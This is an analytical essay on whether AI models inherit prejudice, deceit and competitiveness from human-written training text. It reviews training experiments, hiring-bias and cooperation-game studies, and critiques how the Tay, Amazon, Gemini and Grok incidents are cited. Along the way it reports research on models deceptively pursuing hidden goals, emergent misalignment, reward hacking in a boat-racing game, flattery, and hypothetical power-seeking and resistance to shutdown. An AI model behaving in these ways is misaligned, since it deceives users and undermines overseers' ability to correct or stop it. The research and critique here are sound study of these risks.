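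The filtered model made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model, which suggests that existing writing about AI does some harm. But the filter removed discussion of AI in general as well as stories about evil machines, so the comparison cannot show which kind was responsible. Post-training then erased most of the difference on the matching questions.

In this study, adding stories with admirable AI characters had a weak effect, much weaker than adding documents that stated directly what an AI did in a dangerous situation. The stories included a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a steadfast AI companion. The direct documents resembled the test questions more closely, and much of a story's text describes plot and scenery. The experiment did not test whether novels about murderous computers make models worse, because all the stories were about good characters.

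The study has other limits. The models were far smaller than commercial ones, and the researchers trained each version only once. The models only had to choose between two written options, which is easier than carrying out a deception over many steps. The effect may be narrow, since the documents hardly changed the models' scores on a standard personality test. The study is strong evidence that text about AI can influence how a model answers questions about AI, but it did not measure prejudice against any group of people.

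### Later training that erases or spreads a tendency

A smaller experiment found that a tendency learned from documents can disappear quickly. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, on about 3,000 invented documents that associated helpful AI with compassion for animals. The model scored 77 per cent on a 26-question animal welfare test, while a version trained on questions and answers with similar content scored 40 per cent. After both were trained on 5,000 examples of unrelated instructions, the first model no longer scored higher than the second.

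The model trained on documents had 5.12 million relevant tokens and the model trained on answers had only 0.19 million, so it is hard to say whether documents teach values better or whether there was simply more text to learn from. The amount of text may also help explain why the advantage was lost. Tice and colleagues' late additions contained about 500 million tokens of invented text, roughly a hundred times as many as the documents here, and their effects survived a much longer post-training. However, the two studies differed in many other ways.

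Later training can also give a model a tendency that extends far beyond the examples it was trained on. In emergent misalignment, a model that otherwise behaves well becomes broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on a narrow set of unsafe examples. Tice and colleagues credit the discovery of this effect to Betley and colleagues in 2025. For instance, a model fine-tuned on computer code with hidden security holes might then give cruel advice about marriage, even though none of the new examples concerned marriage.

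One explanation is that the model has learned personas, which Brazilek and Tidmarsh describe as clusters of behaviours so tightly linked that prompting one tends to activate the others. Pretraining text contains many examples of people who are careless, cruel and dishonest at once, so fine-tuning on one kind of bad behaviour may make the whole persona more likely. On this account, the pretraining text makes this broader change possible, and the fine-tuning triggers it.

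Tice and colleagues tested whether adding well-behaved AI characters to the training text would protect a model from this, and found that it did not. Their result does not refute the explanation, because they added the good characters to the ordinary text without removing the villains.

Emergent misalignment means that a bad answer in the public cases may have come from training on a different subject. The blogger thezvi suspected that something like this was behind Grok's praise of Hitler. Searching the fine-tuning examples for racism would not reveal such a cause.

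### Hiring tests on recent language models

Researchers test a model for prejudice in hiring the way economists have long tested real employers, by sending it two applications that are identical except for a sign of the applicant's race or sex, usually a name. If the model treats the two applications differently, that sign must be the reason. This shows that a bias exists but not which stage of training produced it.

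Early results resembled past discrimination. In a 2024 study, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan, who had worked on the 2017 word-association tests, examined systems that convert each résumé into a vector and look for the closest matches to a job. The systems favoured names associated with white people in 85 per cent of comparisons and disadvantaged Black men most, according to the summary in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026). In 2025, An and colleagues tested leading chatbot models on over 360,000 randomised résumés. The models gave Black men lower scores but favoured Black women.

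More recent tests often find the opposite of the historical pattern. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models to judge 24,024 pairs of applicants for real job postings. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, still favoured white-named applicants, accepting only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. The difference of 510 is 2.12 per cent of all pairs, slightly more than the 1.6-percentage-point gap a field experiment measured among large American employers.

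None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and the other four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5-turbo was also the only model that significantly favoured men. Most of the others favoured women, in one case by 5.80 points.

Gao and colleagues suggest that newer post-training reversed a bias that models had learned from pretraining text. That is plausible, but they did not test any model before its post-training. The contrast between generations also depends heavily on GPT-3.5-turbo, their only model from 2023. It had gone through post-training too, so post-training does not guarantee a reversal.

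The size of the preference also depends on the prompt. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, first gave models simple hiring tasks with a warning against discrimination, and found little bias. They then added realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. With these details, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12 per cent.

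The models still showed bias when Karvonen and Marks removed names from some résumés and added membership of an alumni network from either a historically Black college or a mostly white one. When the researchers asked for reasons, the models gave neutral-sounding ones that did not mention race, so reading them would not have revealed the bias.

The study also tested what happened inside the models. At each layer of a network, a list of numbers v represents the text. The researchers found the direction u in which these numbers differed most consistently between, say, applications from Black and white people. They set every application to the midpoint b between the two groups along that direction:

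new v = v + (b − v·u) × u

If the average values for the two groups were 2 and 4, for example, every application would have the value 3. The rest of the information in v stayed the same. Bias usually fell below 1 per cent and always below 2.5 per cent. The models' internal representation of race and sex was therefore a cause of the unequal decisions. The experiment does not show whether the models learned to use it this way from pretraining text or post-training.

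A model can also favour women on one question and men on another. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé and rated her as better qualified, but recommended lower pay for her. Some models offered women about 89 cents for every dollar they offered men. A company that tested only its model's hiring decisions would miss this pay gap and conclude that the model favoured women.

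### Hiring decisions before and after post-training

Two studies from 2026 tested the same models before and after post-training, which helps show where these preferences come from. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) examined 29 models and 177 occupations. They compared ten pairs, each made up of a base model and its post-trained version. The applications explicitly stated each candidate's race, sex and disability.

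Wang and colleagues report that post-training increased the advantage of women by 396 per cent and that of Black candidates by 413 per cent. It also increased the penalty for disabled candidates by 152 per cent. Percentages this large can mislead when the starting point is small. Working back from the published changes gives roughly these differences in how often the models selected each group:

| | Base models | Post-trained models |
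|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | 3% more often | 13% more often |
| Black candidates compared with white candidates | 2% more often | 10% more often |
| Disabled candidates compared with others | 3% less often | 8% less often |

Base models already leaned slightly in the same directions. Human employers have shown the opposite racial bias. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which employers gave Black applicants 32 per cent fewer positive responses than equally qualified white ones. Employers and models both penalised disabled applicants, but the employers' penalty was much larger, at 41 per cent.

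Post-training may have revealed some of these preferences rather than created them. Base models are poor at following instructions, and in this study their answers barely depended on qualifications. If a base model answered at random four times out of five and otherwise followed a fixed rule favouring women, its measured preference would be only a fifth as strong as the rule. If post-training then stopped the random answers, the measured preference would grow fivefold without any change in the rule.

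According to the study's figures, post-training multiplied the weight that models gave to various qualifications by between 3.4 and 4.5. It multiplied the advantages of women and Black candidates by about 5, so a rough comparison suggests that most of that growth could have come from a general drop in random answers. The disability penalty grew less than the weight on qualifications, by a factor of about 2.5.

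Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the disability penalty in 110,295 safety examples from the post-training data for Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers have published all their training data. Disability appeared in 4.6 per cent of the examples, race in 5.1 per cent and gender in 5.8 per cent. Examples that argued for equal treatment were 34 per cent less common for disability than for gender, and 40 per cent less common than for race. This fits the idea that models learn to favour the groups that their safety examples defend. Testing that idea would require adding examples that argue for equal treatment of disabled people and repeating the training.

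*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) found much smaller changes for race and sex. Ten models, each tested before and after post-training, chose between two candidates for 76 occupations. The candidates' names signalled their race and sex. On average, post-training raised the callback rates of Black and female candidates by 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points, and a few unusual models produced most of this increase.

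Two of those models provide the best evidence in either study that prejudice can come from pretraining. Before post-training, Google's Gemma 3 and IBM's Granite 4 chose Black candidates 7.1 and 6.5 points less often than white ones. Afterwards, Gemma's gap was a negligible 0.2 points, and Granite chose Black candidates 1.0 point more often than white ones. Without these two models, the average effect of post-training on racial bias was close to zero. Most of the other models had little racial bias of this kind for post-training to remove.

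Post-training changed the treatment of older applicants more consistently. It lowered their callback rate by 3.6 points on average, with declines in eight of the ten models. Post-training removed Granite 4's bias against Black applicants, but afterwards the model had a 10-point gap against older applicants, where before it had none. In the Olmo models, the age bias grew during fine-tuning on example answers.

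The two studies may disagree about race and sex because they used different models and tasks. Stating that a candidate is Black may also have a stronger effect than implying it with a name, especially if post-training has taught the model to be careful when race comes up. Running both kinds of application through the same pairs of models could settle this.

These results complicate the inherited-bias account, because a model that copied past hiring decisions would probably favour white applicants. But pretraining text also includes novels, laws and arguments against discrimination, from which a model could learn a slight preference for a disadvantaged group. The examples and ratings used in post-training also come from people. A model that favours Black candidates may therefore have learned that preference from human data other than records of discriminatory hiring.

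A model with a reversed bias is still unfair, because a man who loses an interview when a model favours women is treated unequally. The pattern resembles that of Gemini's pictures, where an attempt to correct one bias probably produced another, but no developer has said that it set out to favour anyone in hiring.

None of these hiring studies changed the pretraining text. Bone and colleagues cite Itzhak and colleagues (2025), who found that cognitive biases in language models come mainly from pretraining and secondarily from later instruction training. Cognitive biases are systematic errors of judgment, not prejudice against groups. GPT-4chan and the work with cleaned posts from the same message board come closer to testing the effect of prejudiced text, but both used fine-tuning rather than changing the pretraining text.

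### Cooperation and competition in games

People sometimes extend the inherited-bias account from prejudice to competitiveness, arguing that a model trained on human writing will learn to compete as people do. Researchers study competitiveness with games in which each player gains by being selfish but everyone does better if all cooperate. In a public-goods game, for example, three players each have one point to keep or put into a pool. The pool grows by half, and all three share it equally. If all three contribute, each ends with 1.5 points. If only two do, they end with 1 point each and the third has 2.

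Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Coopshift*, compared seven families of language models at three points in their development: after pretraining, after fine-tuning on example answers, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of the same model played one another for 200 rounds. The table shows how often the models cooperated in five games when they could see up to 40 earlier rounds, averaged over four levels of payoff:

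| Cooperative choice | Base model | After example answers | After preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute to a shared pool | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Take less from a common resource | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Pay to give others a larger benefit | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| Pay for a benefit that everyone shares | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| Join a project that needs enough members | 87% | 76% | 78% |

The base models competed least in all five games. They might have been expected to compete most if pretraining on human text had made the models competitive. Cooperation fell mostly during the first stage of post-training, when the models learned to imitate example answers.

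Some of the base models' cooperation may have been random. In the third game, they paid to help others 54 per cent of the time whether the total benefit was 2.4 times the cost or only 1.1 times. Tossing a coin would give almost the same result. But chance cannot explain the cooperation rates of 76 and 87 per cent in the last two games, so the base models did have some preference for cooperating there.

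A longer memory made the post-trained models less cooperative. When Liu and colleagues let players see 40 past rounds instead of two, average cooperation over six games fell by 8 points for models that had completed the first stage of post-training, by 11 points for those that had also completed the second, and by about 1 point for base models. This may be because a player who sees a partner's past selfishness stops cooperating, the partner sees this and stops too, and neither tries to start again. People show a related decline in public-goods experiments.

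Post-training does not always make models selfish. In one model family, later training to follow instructions raised cooperation again. In a single round with no history, models trained on preferences or rewards contributed about 9 points more to the public pool than those trained only on example answers. This difference disappeared over repeated rounds.

Liu and colleagues also kept the model and the record of past rounds the same but changed the instructions, telling the model either that the current round was the last or that there was a 99 per cent chance of another. Models told that another round was likely were 15 points more likely to spare the common resource, but their contributions to the public pool were almost unchanged on average. Instructions can therefore change competitive behaviour without any change in training, though the effect depends on the game.

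A player's personality in the game also matters. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), two copies of GPT-4o that both had the more cooperative of two personalities cooperated fully in every game. Pairs that included the other personality generally cooperated less at the end of repeated games than in a single round. Both personalities came from the same model, so differences in pretraining text cannot explain the gap between them.

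Commercial models differ widely in how often they cooperate. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Across four generations, the rate for OpenAI's models fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent, while the rate for Google's rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent.

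Developers probably all draw on much of the same web text, so human competitiveness in that text poorly explains such large differences between their models. Each company's choices, including its post-training, explain them better. But the models also differ in size and design, and Affonso's comparison does not separate these influences.

None of these three studies isolates pretraining text as a cause of competitive behaviour. Liu and colleagues come closest to identifying a cause, but they used models trained by others and did not control the content of the example answers. A direct test would use the method of Tice and colleagues to train otherwise identical models on text with more or less writing about human rivalry and cooperation, then have the models play the same games before and after post-training. The cost would be modest by industry standards, since Tice and colleagues estimate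 that each of their models cost about $35,000 to train fully.

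## How the cases are cited and miscited in arguments about AI safety

Experiments provide little evidence that models learn competitiveness from human text, and mixed evidence that they learn prejudice from it. Many writers on AI safety and ethics instead cite Tay, Amazon's tool or Grok as proof that AI takes on human faults, and some conclude that more capable systems will be deceitful and competitive too. Their accounts often differ from their sources, sometimes about what caused the failure.

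### What Tay "was trained on"

In *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (2017), Henderson, Sinha and colleagues warn that chatbots which learn from online conversations pick up the prejudices in them. Tay is their example of a live system. They write that its slurs "had been present in the content Tay was trained on". They give no citation in that sentence, but in the one before it they refer readers to Neff and Nagy's study for a description of the case.

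Neff and Nagy studied how people thought about Tay, not its training data. They collected 1,000 tweets by different users about the bot's behaviour and personality and sorted them by theme. They state that their goal was not to "explain how and why Tay became antisocial". They mention a cause in passing, writing that Tay "echoed the racism and harassment that was fed into it", but this refers to what users did on Twitter. Microsoft has not published the material Tay had before its launch, so outsiders cannot check it for slurs.

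Henderson and colleagues may have meant users' messages, since Neff and Nagy describe Tay as learning from its interactions with Twitter users, and a program that stores such messages for reuse could be said to train on them. But the next sentence in the 2017 paper fits this reading badly. It says that Tay encoded the biases and "then" spread them through its interactions with users, which puts the learning before the conversations. The surrounding paragraphs also concern datasets that researchers collect in advance. On either reading, the claim goes beyond the evidence, because nobody has shown that Tay stored one user's abuse and used it to answer other people.

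The paper's own experiment supports its warning better than Tay does. Henderson and colleagues trained two dialogue models on a collection of Twitter conversations, then used a hate speech detector to check the tweets and the models' replies. They generated replies by random sampling, which picks each word according to the probability the model gives it, and by beam search, which looks for a reply that is highly probable as a whole.

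| Text checked | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets in the collection | 0.63% | 3.63% |
| First model, random sampling | 0.65% | 4.06% |
| Second model, random sampling | 0.47% | 3.60% |
| First model, beam search | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| Second model, beam search | 0.06% | 0.48% |

With random sampling, the models produced hateful language about as often as the people whose tweets they were trained on. The inherited-bias account predicts this. With beam search, most of that language disappeared, although the models and their training data were the same. The rates are approximate because the detection software makes mistakes. In another collection, for example, it classified the computing phrase "killing a process" as hate speech.

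*Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (Andreu Perez, Deligianni and colleagues, 2018), a white paper from a British research network, discusses Tay under the heading "Human Bias in Artificial Intelligence". The passage begins with the *Science* study of word associations and ends with a beauty contest in which an AI juror eliminated most Black contestants because, according to the white paper, its training data contained too few people with dark skin. Nobody was attacking the systems in those two examples, whereas Tay, by the white paper's own description, began making racist remarks while "learning from its exchanges with humans".

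In its introduction, the same white paper instead cites Tay as an example of AI's lack of common sense, because the bot could not distinguish between positive and negative interactions with people. This explanation is closer to what Microsoft's critics said, since it concerns how Tay handled users' messages and not what it had learned beforehand.

### Details that changed in later accounts

Even a study that criticised the press coverage of Tay got some facts wrong. *Tay is you. The attribution of responsibility in the algorithmic culture* (Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé, 2019) analysed news stories about Tay from April to November 2016 and called the coverage "simplistic, non-critical and misleading". Its summary gives Tay's launch day as a Saturday instead of Wednesday, 23 March 2016, and misdescribes Tay's return a week later.

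Two essays for Christian readers also alter details. Mesman's *The problem with artificial intelligence is us* (2023) and Driscoll's essay for Premier Christianity (2025) both discuss Tay alongside Sydney, the persona that users drew out of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. The table compares some of these claims, and two about Amazon, with the earlier record.

| Later claim | Earlier record |
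|---|---|
| Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues: Microsoft launched a renewed Tay on 30 March, which soon behaved even worse | Microsoft said it had put Tay online inadvertently; Tay repeatedly told users that they were too fast |
| Driscoll: Sydney was Tay's successor | Microsoft followed Tay with the chatbot Zo |
| Mesman: a hospital algorithm used data showing that Black patients had less money to spend on care | The algorithm predicted medical costs, which were lower for Black patients than for equally ill white patients |
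| Goodman: Amazon's tool learned from the résumés of its existing engineers | Dastin: it learned from résumés that people had submitted to Amazon over ten years |
| Other retellings: most of those applicants were white men | Dastin: most were men; he does not report their race |

The claim about Sydney does little harm to Driscoll's argument, but the claims about Amazon matter more. A tool trained only on the résumés of existing engineers could not have learned to copy recruiters' unfair rejections, so Goodman's version rules out one of the main explanations that Dastin's leaves open. Describing the applicants as white also suggests that the tool was racially biased, which Dastin's sources did not allege.

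### The argument from withdrawn systems to future AI

Some writers go on from what AI systems have done to what more advanced ones will do. They seldom set the argument out in full, but it needs at least these steps:

1. AI systems learn from data that people have produced.
2. The withdrawn systems show that a system which learns from such data inherits human faults.
3. People are deceitful and competitive as well as prejudiced.
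4. Advanced AI systems will learn from the same kind of data.
5. Advanced AI systems will therefore inherit deceit and competitiveness.

Twitter users were already citing Tay as a warning about AI in the spring of 2016. One, quoted by Neff and Nagy, wrote that AI poses a threat because it "will follow human vulnerabilities". Others compared Tay to the murderous machines of the *Terminator* films. Neff and Nagy thought that a chatbot's abilities did not justify treating Tay as an objective reflection of humanity.

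In a popular version of the argument, Mesman says she thinks Sydney sounded like people at their worst online because Microsoft had taken its language from the internet. She treats Tay as an earlier case of the same problem. An AI trained on human behaviour, she writes, "will tend to replicate our worst flaws, only more efficiently". She fears that a superhuman AI will have "perfected the ability to act just like us at our worst".

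Mesman herself cites a 2022 study that does not fit this account. In it, AI could identify patients' race from X-rays and other medical images, often when clinical experts could not. A system with an ability that doctors lack does more than reproduce their habits. It might still cause harm, but nobody could predict that harm by listing human flaws.

Driscoll supports the argument with two earlier predictions. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom predicted that giving an AI motives such as love, hate or pride would take deliberate and expensive effort, and in 2015 Yann LeCun said that AIs would not have destructive emotions "unless we build these emotions into them". Chatbots that threatened people appeared soon afterwards. Driscoll treats them as reflecting the doctrine of total depravity, the Christian teaching that sin affects every part of human nature. *AI and the Doctrine of Sin* develops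 this connection from a conference talk he gave in 2024.

Sydney is fair evidence that a chatbot can produce hostile and jealous language without anyone intending it. It is weaker evidence against Bostrom and LeCun, who were discussing motives, because a reply that sounds jealous shows a motive only if it reflects a lasting disposition. Tay's dictated tweets are no evidence on the question, because users chose the words.

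### Where the argument fails

The weakest step is from the withdrawn systems to a general rule. The cases had different causes, and they are also a selected sample, because companies withdrew these systems after something had gone wrong. Suppose companies release 1,000 chatbots trained on web text and withdraw five of them for hateful replies. The list of five would look the same whether the other 995 were harmless or just as bad but less noticed. We therefore cannot learn from a list of failures how often training on human data leads to them. To find out, a researcher would also have to examine systems that stayed in use, such as XiaoIce.

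Another difficulty is that the argument's five steps would also predict that advanced AI will be kind. Human writing contains honesty, patience and cooperation along with deceit and rivalry, so if learning from people were enough to pass on their faults, it should pass on their virtues too. Anyone who expects AI to learn only the faults has to explain why.

The Melbourne Anglican (2025) argues that developers pay people to reward good answers, but that this only teaches a model "to simulate virtue when convenient". It also warns of the moral harm of training AI to please people. GPT-4o's flattery makes that warning reasonable, but a model that learns to please because it is rewarded for pleasing has not inherited the fault from pretraining text. The claim about simulated virtue is hard to assess without a definition of real virtue in a model. If it means that post-training never changes a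 model's underlying tendencies, the experiments of Tice and colleagues only partly support it, because post-training weakened, but did not remove, the tendencies that models had learned from documents.

Deceit also differs from prejudice in how a chatbot could produce it. A chatbot can post a slur by copying a sentence that somebody wrote, but nobody has written about what the chatbot has just done, so to lie about that it would have to apply a general pattern of lying to its own situation. A language model might learn to do this from stories about liars, but a retrieved or dictated sentence on Twitter is no evidence that it has. Tice and colleagues' experiments are better evidence for the conclusion than any of the withdrawn systems.

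### Tay and Grok in an argument for human oversight

Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) make an academic version of the argument in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, which gives twelve reasons for not building AI that sets its own goals without responsible human oversight. One is headed "Inductive AI inherits human attributes", where "inductive" means generalising from examples. They write that bias, prejudice and deception may be embedded in "the training data or algorithms", and add that these attributes have not disappeared in humans over the generations.

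The words "or algorithms" make the claim broader than the inherited-bias account. Adewumi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Greenblatt and colleagues as an example of deception, in which some models appeared helpful while secretly pursuing other goals. The study supports the claim that models can behave deceptively, but it does not establish that they learned to do so from human writing, and Adewumi and colleagues give no separate evidence that they did.

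Tay and Grok appear in an appendix of fifteen pieces of evidence, most of which the paper describes as examples of misaligned values. Each gets a one-line description and a link, with no account of the cause. The link for Tay leads to Peter Lee's apology on Microsoft's blog, in which he attributes Tay's behavior to a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability. The argument about inherited attributes requires a different explanation.

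The list also covers very different kinds of incidents, including a fatal crash involving a Tesla in self-driving mode, a hacked robot vacuum cleaner, and job cuts at Microsoft and other firms. Adewumi and colleagues say that some items illustrate other risks, and they do not claim that every case of misaligned values was inherited from people. A reader who comes to the appendix from the section on inheritance may still take Tay and Grok as proof that such values are inherited.

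If Lee's account is right, Tay better fits the paper's separate argument about security. Adewumi and colleagues warn that attackers can make a system misbehave in ways they choose by planting altered examples, sometimes fewer than 50, in its training data. But this argument too would apply only if Tay learned from hostile messages rather than merely repeating them.

Adewumi and colleagues also point out that a system trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards its successes, has no inherent motivation to avoid deception if deceiving people earns a higher reward. Such a system could learn to deceive even if it had never read a human lie.

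The paper's recommendation of oversight does not depend on what caused the fault. A person who had to approve Tay's tweets could have stopped the worst of them, whether they came from old data, a troll's dictation or a failed filter. Leaving out some of the causes therefore weakens the paper's explanation of AI's faults more than its case for oversight.

### Tay as evidence about control

*Rogue AIs*, a 2023 chapter by Hendrycks and colleagues about systems that pursue goals against human interests, cites Tay to show "how difficult it is to control AIs". It notes that Microsoft had cleaned and filtered Tay's data, yet the bot was writing hateful tweets in less than 24 hours. It blames trolls rather than the original data, saying that Tay "internalized the language it was taught" and then repeated it unprompted.

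The first part of this is accurate, since Microsoft's precautions failed within a day and the company admitted that it had not foreseen the attack. The claim about internalised language has much weaker support. Tay produced offensive replies that nobody had dictated, but no one has traced any of them to the trolls' messages. Hendrycks and colleagues could drop that claim without losing their point, because the dictated tweets are enough to show that Microsoft did not control what Tay posted.

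However, Tay is weak evidence for the chapter's larger worry. *Rogue AIs* describes future systems that might copy themselves to other computers in case people try to switch them off. Microsoft switched Tay off within sixteen hours, and Tay did nothing to prevent it. The case shows that a company can fail to predict what a system will say, but not that the company will be unable to stop it.

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) separates these two problems by treating Tay as an accident in a complex, closely connected system. The paper estimates that Tay's output could do damage within seconds, whereas its operators monitored it on a scale of minutes and could not check every tweet. Tay posted about a hundred tweets a minute, so at five seconds per tweet, Microsoft would have needed nine people checking without a break. The paper also notes that taking Tay offline did no practical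 harm, because it was only a demonstration. A hospital or bank would find it harder to switch off a faulty system it relied on.

*Decoding the Black Box* (2025), a more recent paper on AI governance, attributes Tay's failure to users who manipulated it with offensive messages and to a lack of safeguards against "data poisoning and adversarial inputs". Adversarial inputs are messages designed to make a system fail, which describes the use of the repeat command well. Data poisoning means corrupting the data a system learns from, and there is no good evidence that this happened to Tay.

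The passage from the chapter still reaches new readers. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) includes the longer work that contains it in a "doomsday packet" of reading material, with a quiz. One quiz question is about what happened with Tay in 2016, and one answer option is that it began producing offensive tweets within a day of release. That option is correct, but it leaves out the cause, which is disputed.

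### Routes to deceit and competition without human examples

Unlike the argument from inheritance, most of *Rogue AIs* does not rely on machines copying people. It describes a system that OpenAI trained in 2016 to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which the player scores points for hitting targets along the course. The system found a place where it could hit the same three targets repeatedly, and it never finished the race. It crashed into other boats and set its own on fire, but it scored more points than it could have by racing properly. It failed because the score did not measure what the researchers wanted.

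The chapter puts the hospital algorithm in the same category, because it used medical costs as a stand-in for illness. This citation is more accurate than Mesman's, because the fault lay in what the algorithm was trained to predict. The comparison with the boat is imperfect, though, since the algorithm predicted costs as its developers intended and did not find a loophole.

Competitive behaviour can also arise from a goal. In another OpenAI experiment, agents played hide-and-seek in a space full of movable objects. The hiders were rewarded only for evading the seekers, but they learned to build shelters because shelters helped them hide. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. The robot has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it could not then fetch the coffee. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a system may seek power without any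 "lust for power", because power is useful for many purposes.

The boat and the hiders are evidence that rewards can produce unwanted or unplanned behaviour in simple games. Whether rewards will lead advanced systems to seek power over people is a much larger claim, and the chapter calls the mechanisms behind it more speculative than the other dangers it discusses. But this argument doesn't depend on Tay, Amazon's tool or Grok having inherited anything from their training data, so correcting the history of those cases doesn't affect it.

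### A defence of the loose citations

Writers who say that the withdrawn systems learned their faults from people have a reasonable defence. People wrote the abusive messages sent to Tay. If the point is that machines repeat what people give them, it may hardly matter whether people supplied the words years before the launch or on the same afternoon.

A similar defence applies to Grok, because its instructions could only draw on what it had learned in training. This matters for future systems because nobody can list every careless instruction or hostile message a model will receive, but the developer can decide what goes into the training text.

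The first defence stretches the idea of inheritance too far. Tay did not need to learn anything to repeat a sentence on command. If such repetition counted as inheriting prejudice, a photocopier would inherit the prejudice of any leaflet it copied. If Tay did reuse hostile messages in its replies to other people, it would be fair to say that it "learned" them, but the writer should then say that it learned them from an attack.

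The second defence is sound within limits, but everything a language model writes depends on its training in a similar way. Grok also needed its training text to write a polite answer or a refusal. Saying that a failure depended on something learned is informative only if one can say which material mattered and how much rarer the failure would have been without it. Nobody has measured this for Grok. The defence also fails for Gemini's historical pictures, which went against the usual skew of training pictures.

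CounterPunch's *Is AI Born Biased?* discusses both instructions and training text without confusing them. It attributes Grok's antisemitism to changes that Musk's company made to the chatbot's instructions. It then argues separately that all language models are "born biased" by their training text, and cites research in which ChatGPT rated Mississippi the laziest American state and African nations the least intelligent countries. The article quotes the line about politically incorrect claims, which probably could not by itself have caused Grok's praise of Hitler. This mistake does not affect the argument about training text, which rests on the ChatGPT research.

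### What a wrong cause does to the remedy

Citing these cases loosely is a practical problem because it leads people to the wrong repair. Someone who believes that a system failed because of prejudice in its training data will try to clean or balance the data. The table shows what that repair would have left unfixed in five cases.

| Failure | Remedy that the inherited-bias account suggests | What would remain |
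|---|---|---|
| Tay's dictated tweets | Clean the original text | The repeat command |
| Amazon's low ratings for women | Add more women's résumés | Recruiters' unfair decisions, if the models learned from them |
| Gemini's racially varied Nazi soldiers | Balance the training pictures | Tuning with no exception for history |
| Grok's praise of Hitler | Remove hateful text | An update process that let old instructions back in |
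| GPT-4o's flattery | Remove bigoted text | A reward for answers that users liked |

Cleaning the training data could have helped in some cases. If Grok had been trained on fewer antisemitic texts, it might have responded less hatefully to the old instructions. But if xAI had done nothing else, another mistaken update could have caused a different kind of failure.

Cleaning can also fail when it reaches only part of what a model learns from. Henderson and colleagues trained language models on a large body of text, starting either from ordinary word vectors or from vectors adjusted to reduce gender bias. They gave the models the names of professions and counted the male and female words that followed. After stereotypically male professions, 75.5 per cent of the gendered words were male with the ordinary vectors and 74.4 per cent with the adjusted ones. After stereotypically female professions,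 the figures were 71.5 and 69.6 per cent. The models had probably relearned the associations from the text.

A wrong diagnosis could do more harm when the problem is deceit or competitiveness. If a model misleads people because its training rewards finished tasks more than honest reports, removing every story about a liar from its pretraining text would leave the reward unchanged. The developer would do better to check the model's reports against records of what it did and penalise misleading ones. The racing boat is a simple example of a fault caused by the reward. It had no human prejudice or dishonesty to remove, and the researchers could correct it only by changing how it earned points.

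The cause people give for a failure also affects whom they hold responsible. One of the tweets in Neff and Nagy's sample asked why Microsoft should apologise when Tay "just held up a mirror" to what people find engaging or funny. If Tay only reflected society, Microsoft bears little responsibility, even though it gave Tay a repeat command and a public account. Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues reject this conclusion, arguing that everyone who interacted with Tay shares responsibility for what it did, but that only Microsoft must account for it. Bryson similarly argues that AI bots should never be morally responsible for their actions.

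### Corrected citations

A writer with room for only one sentence on each case could use these:

- In March 2016 users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post hateful sentences by dictating them through a repeat command, and Tay also wrote some offensive replies of its own, whose source remains unknown.
- Amazon abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that, according to anonymous sources who spoke to Reuters, marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and often recommended unqualified people, but nobody has published what Amazon trained it to predict.
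- In February 2024 Google paused Gemini's pictures of people after historical errors and refusals, which it blamed on tuning that showed a range of people where it should not have and on a model that had become too cautious.
- In May 2025 Grok brought up a supposed genocide of white South Africans in unrelated replies after, according to xAI, an employee changed its system prompt without authorisation.
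- In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler after an update that, according to xAI, restored old instructions by mistake, and its training probably contributed too, though no outsider has measured how much.
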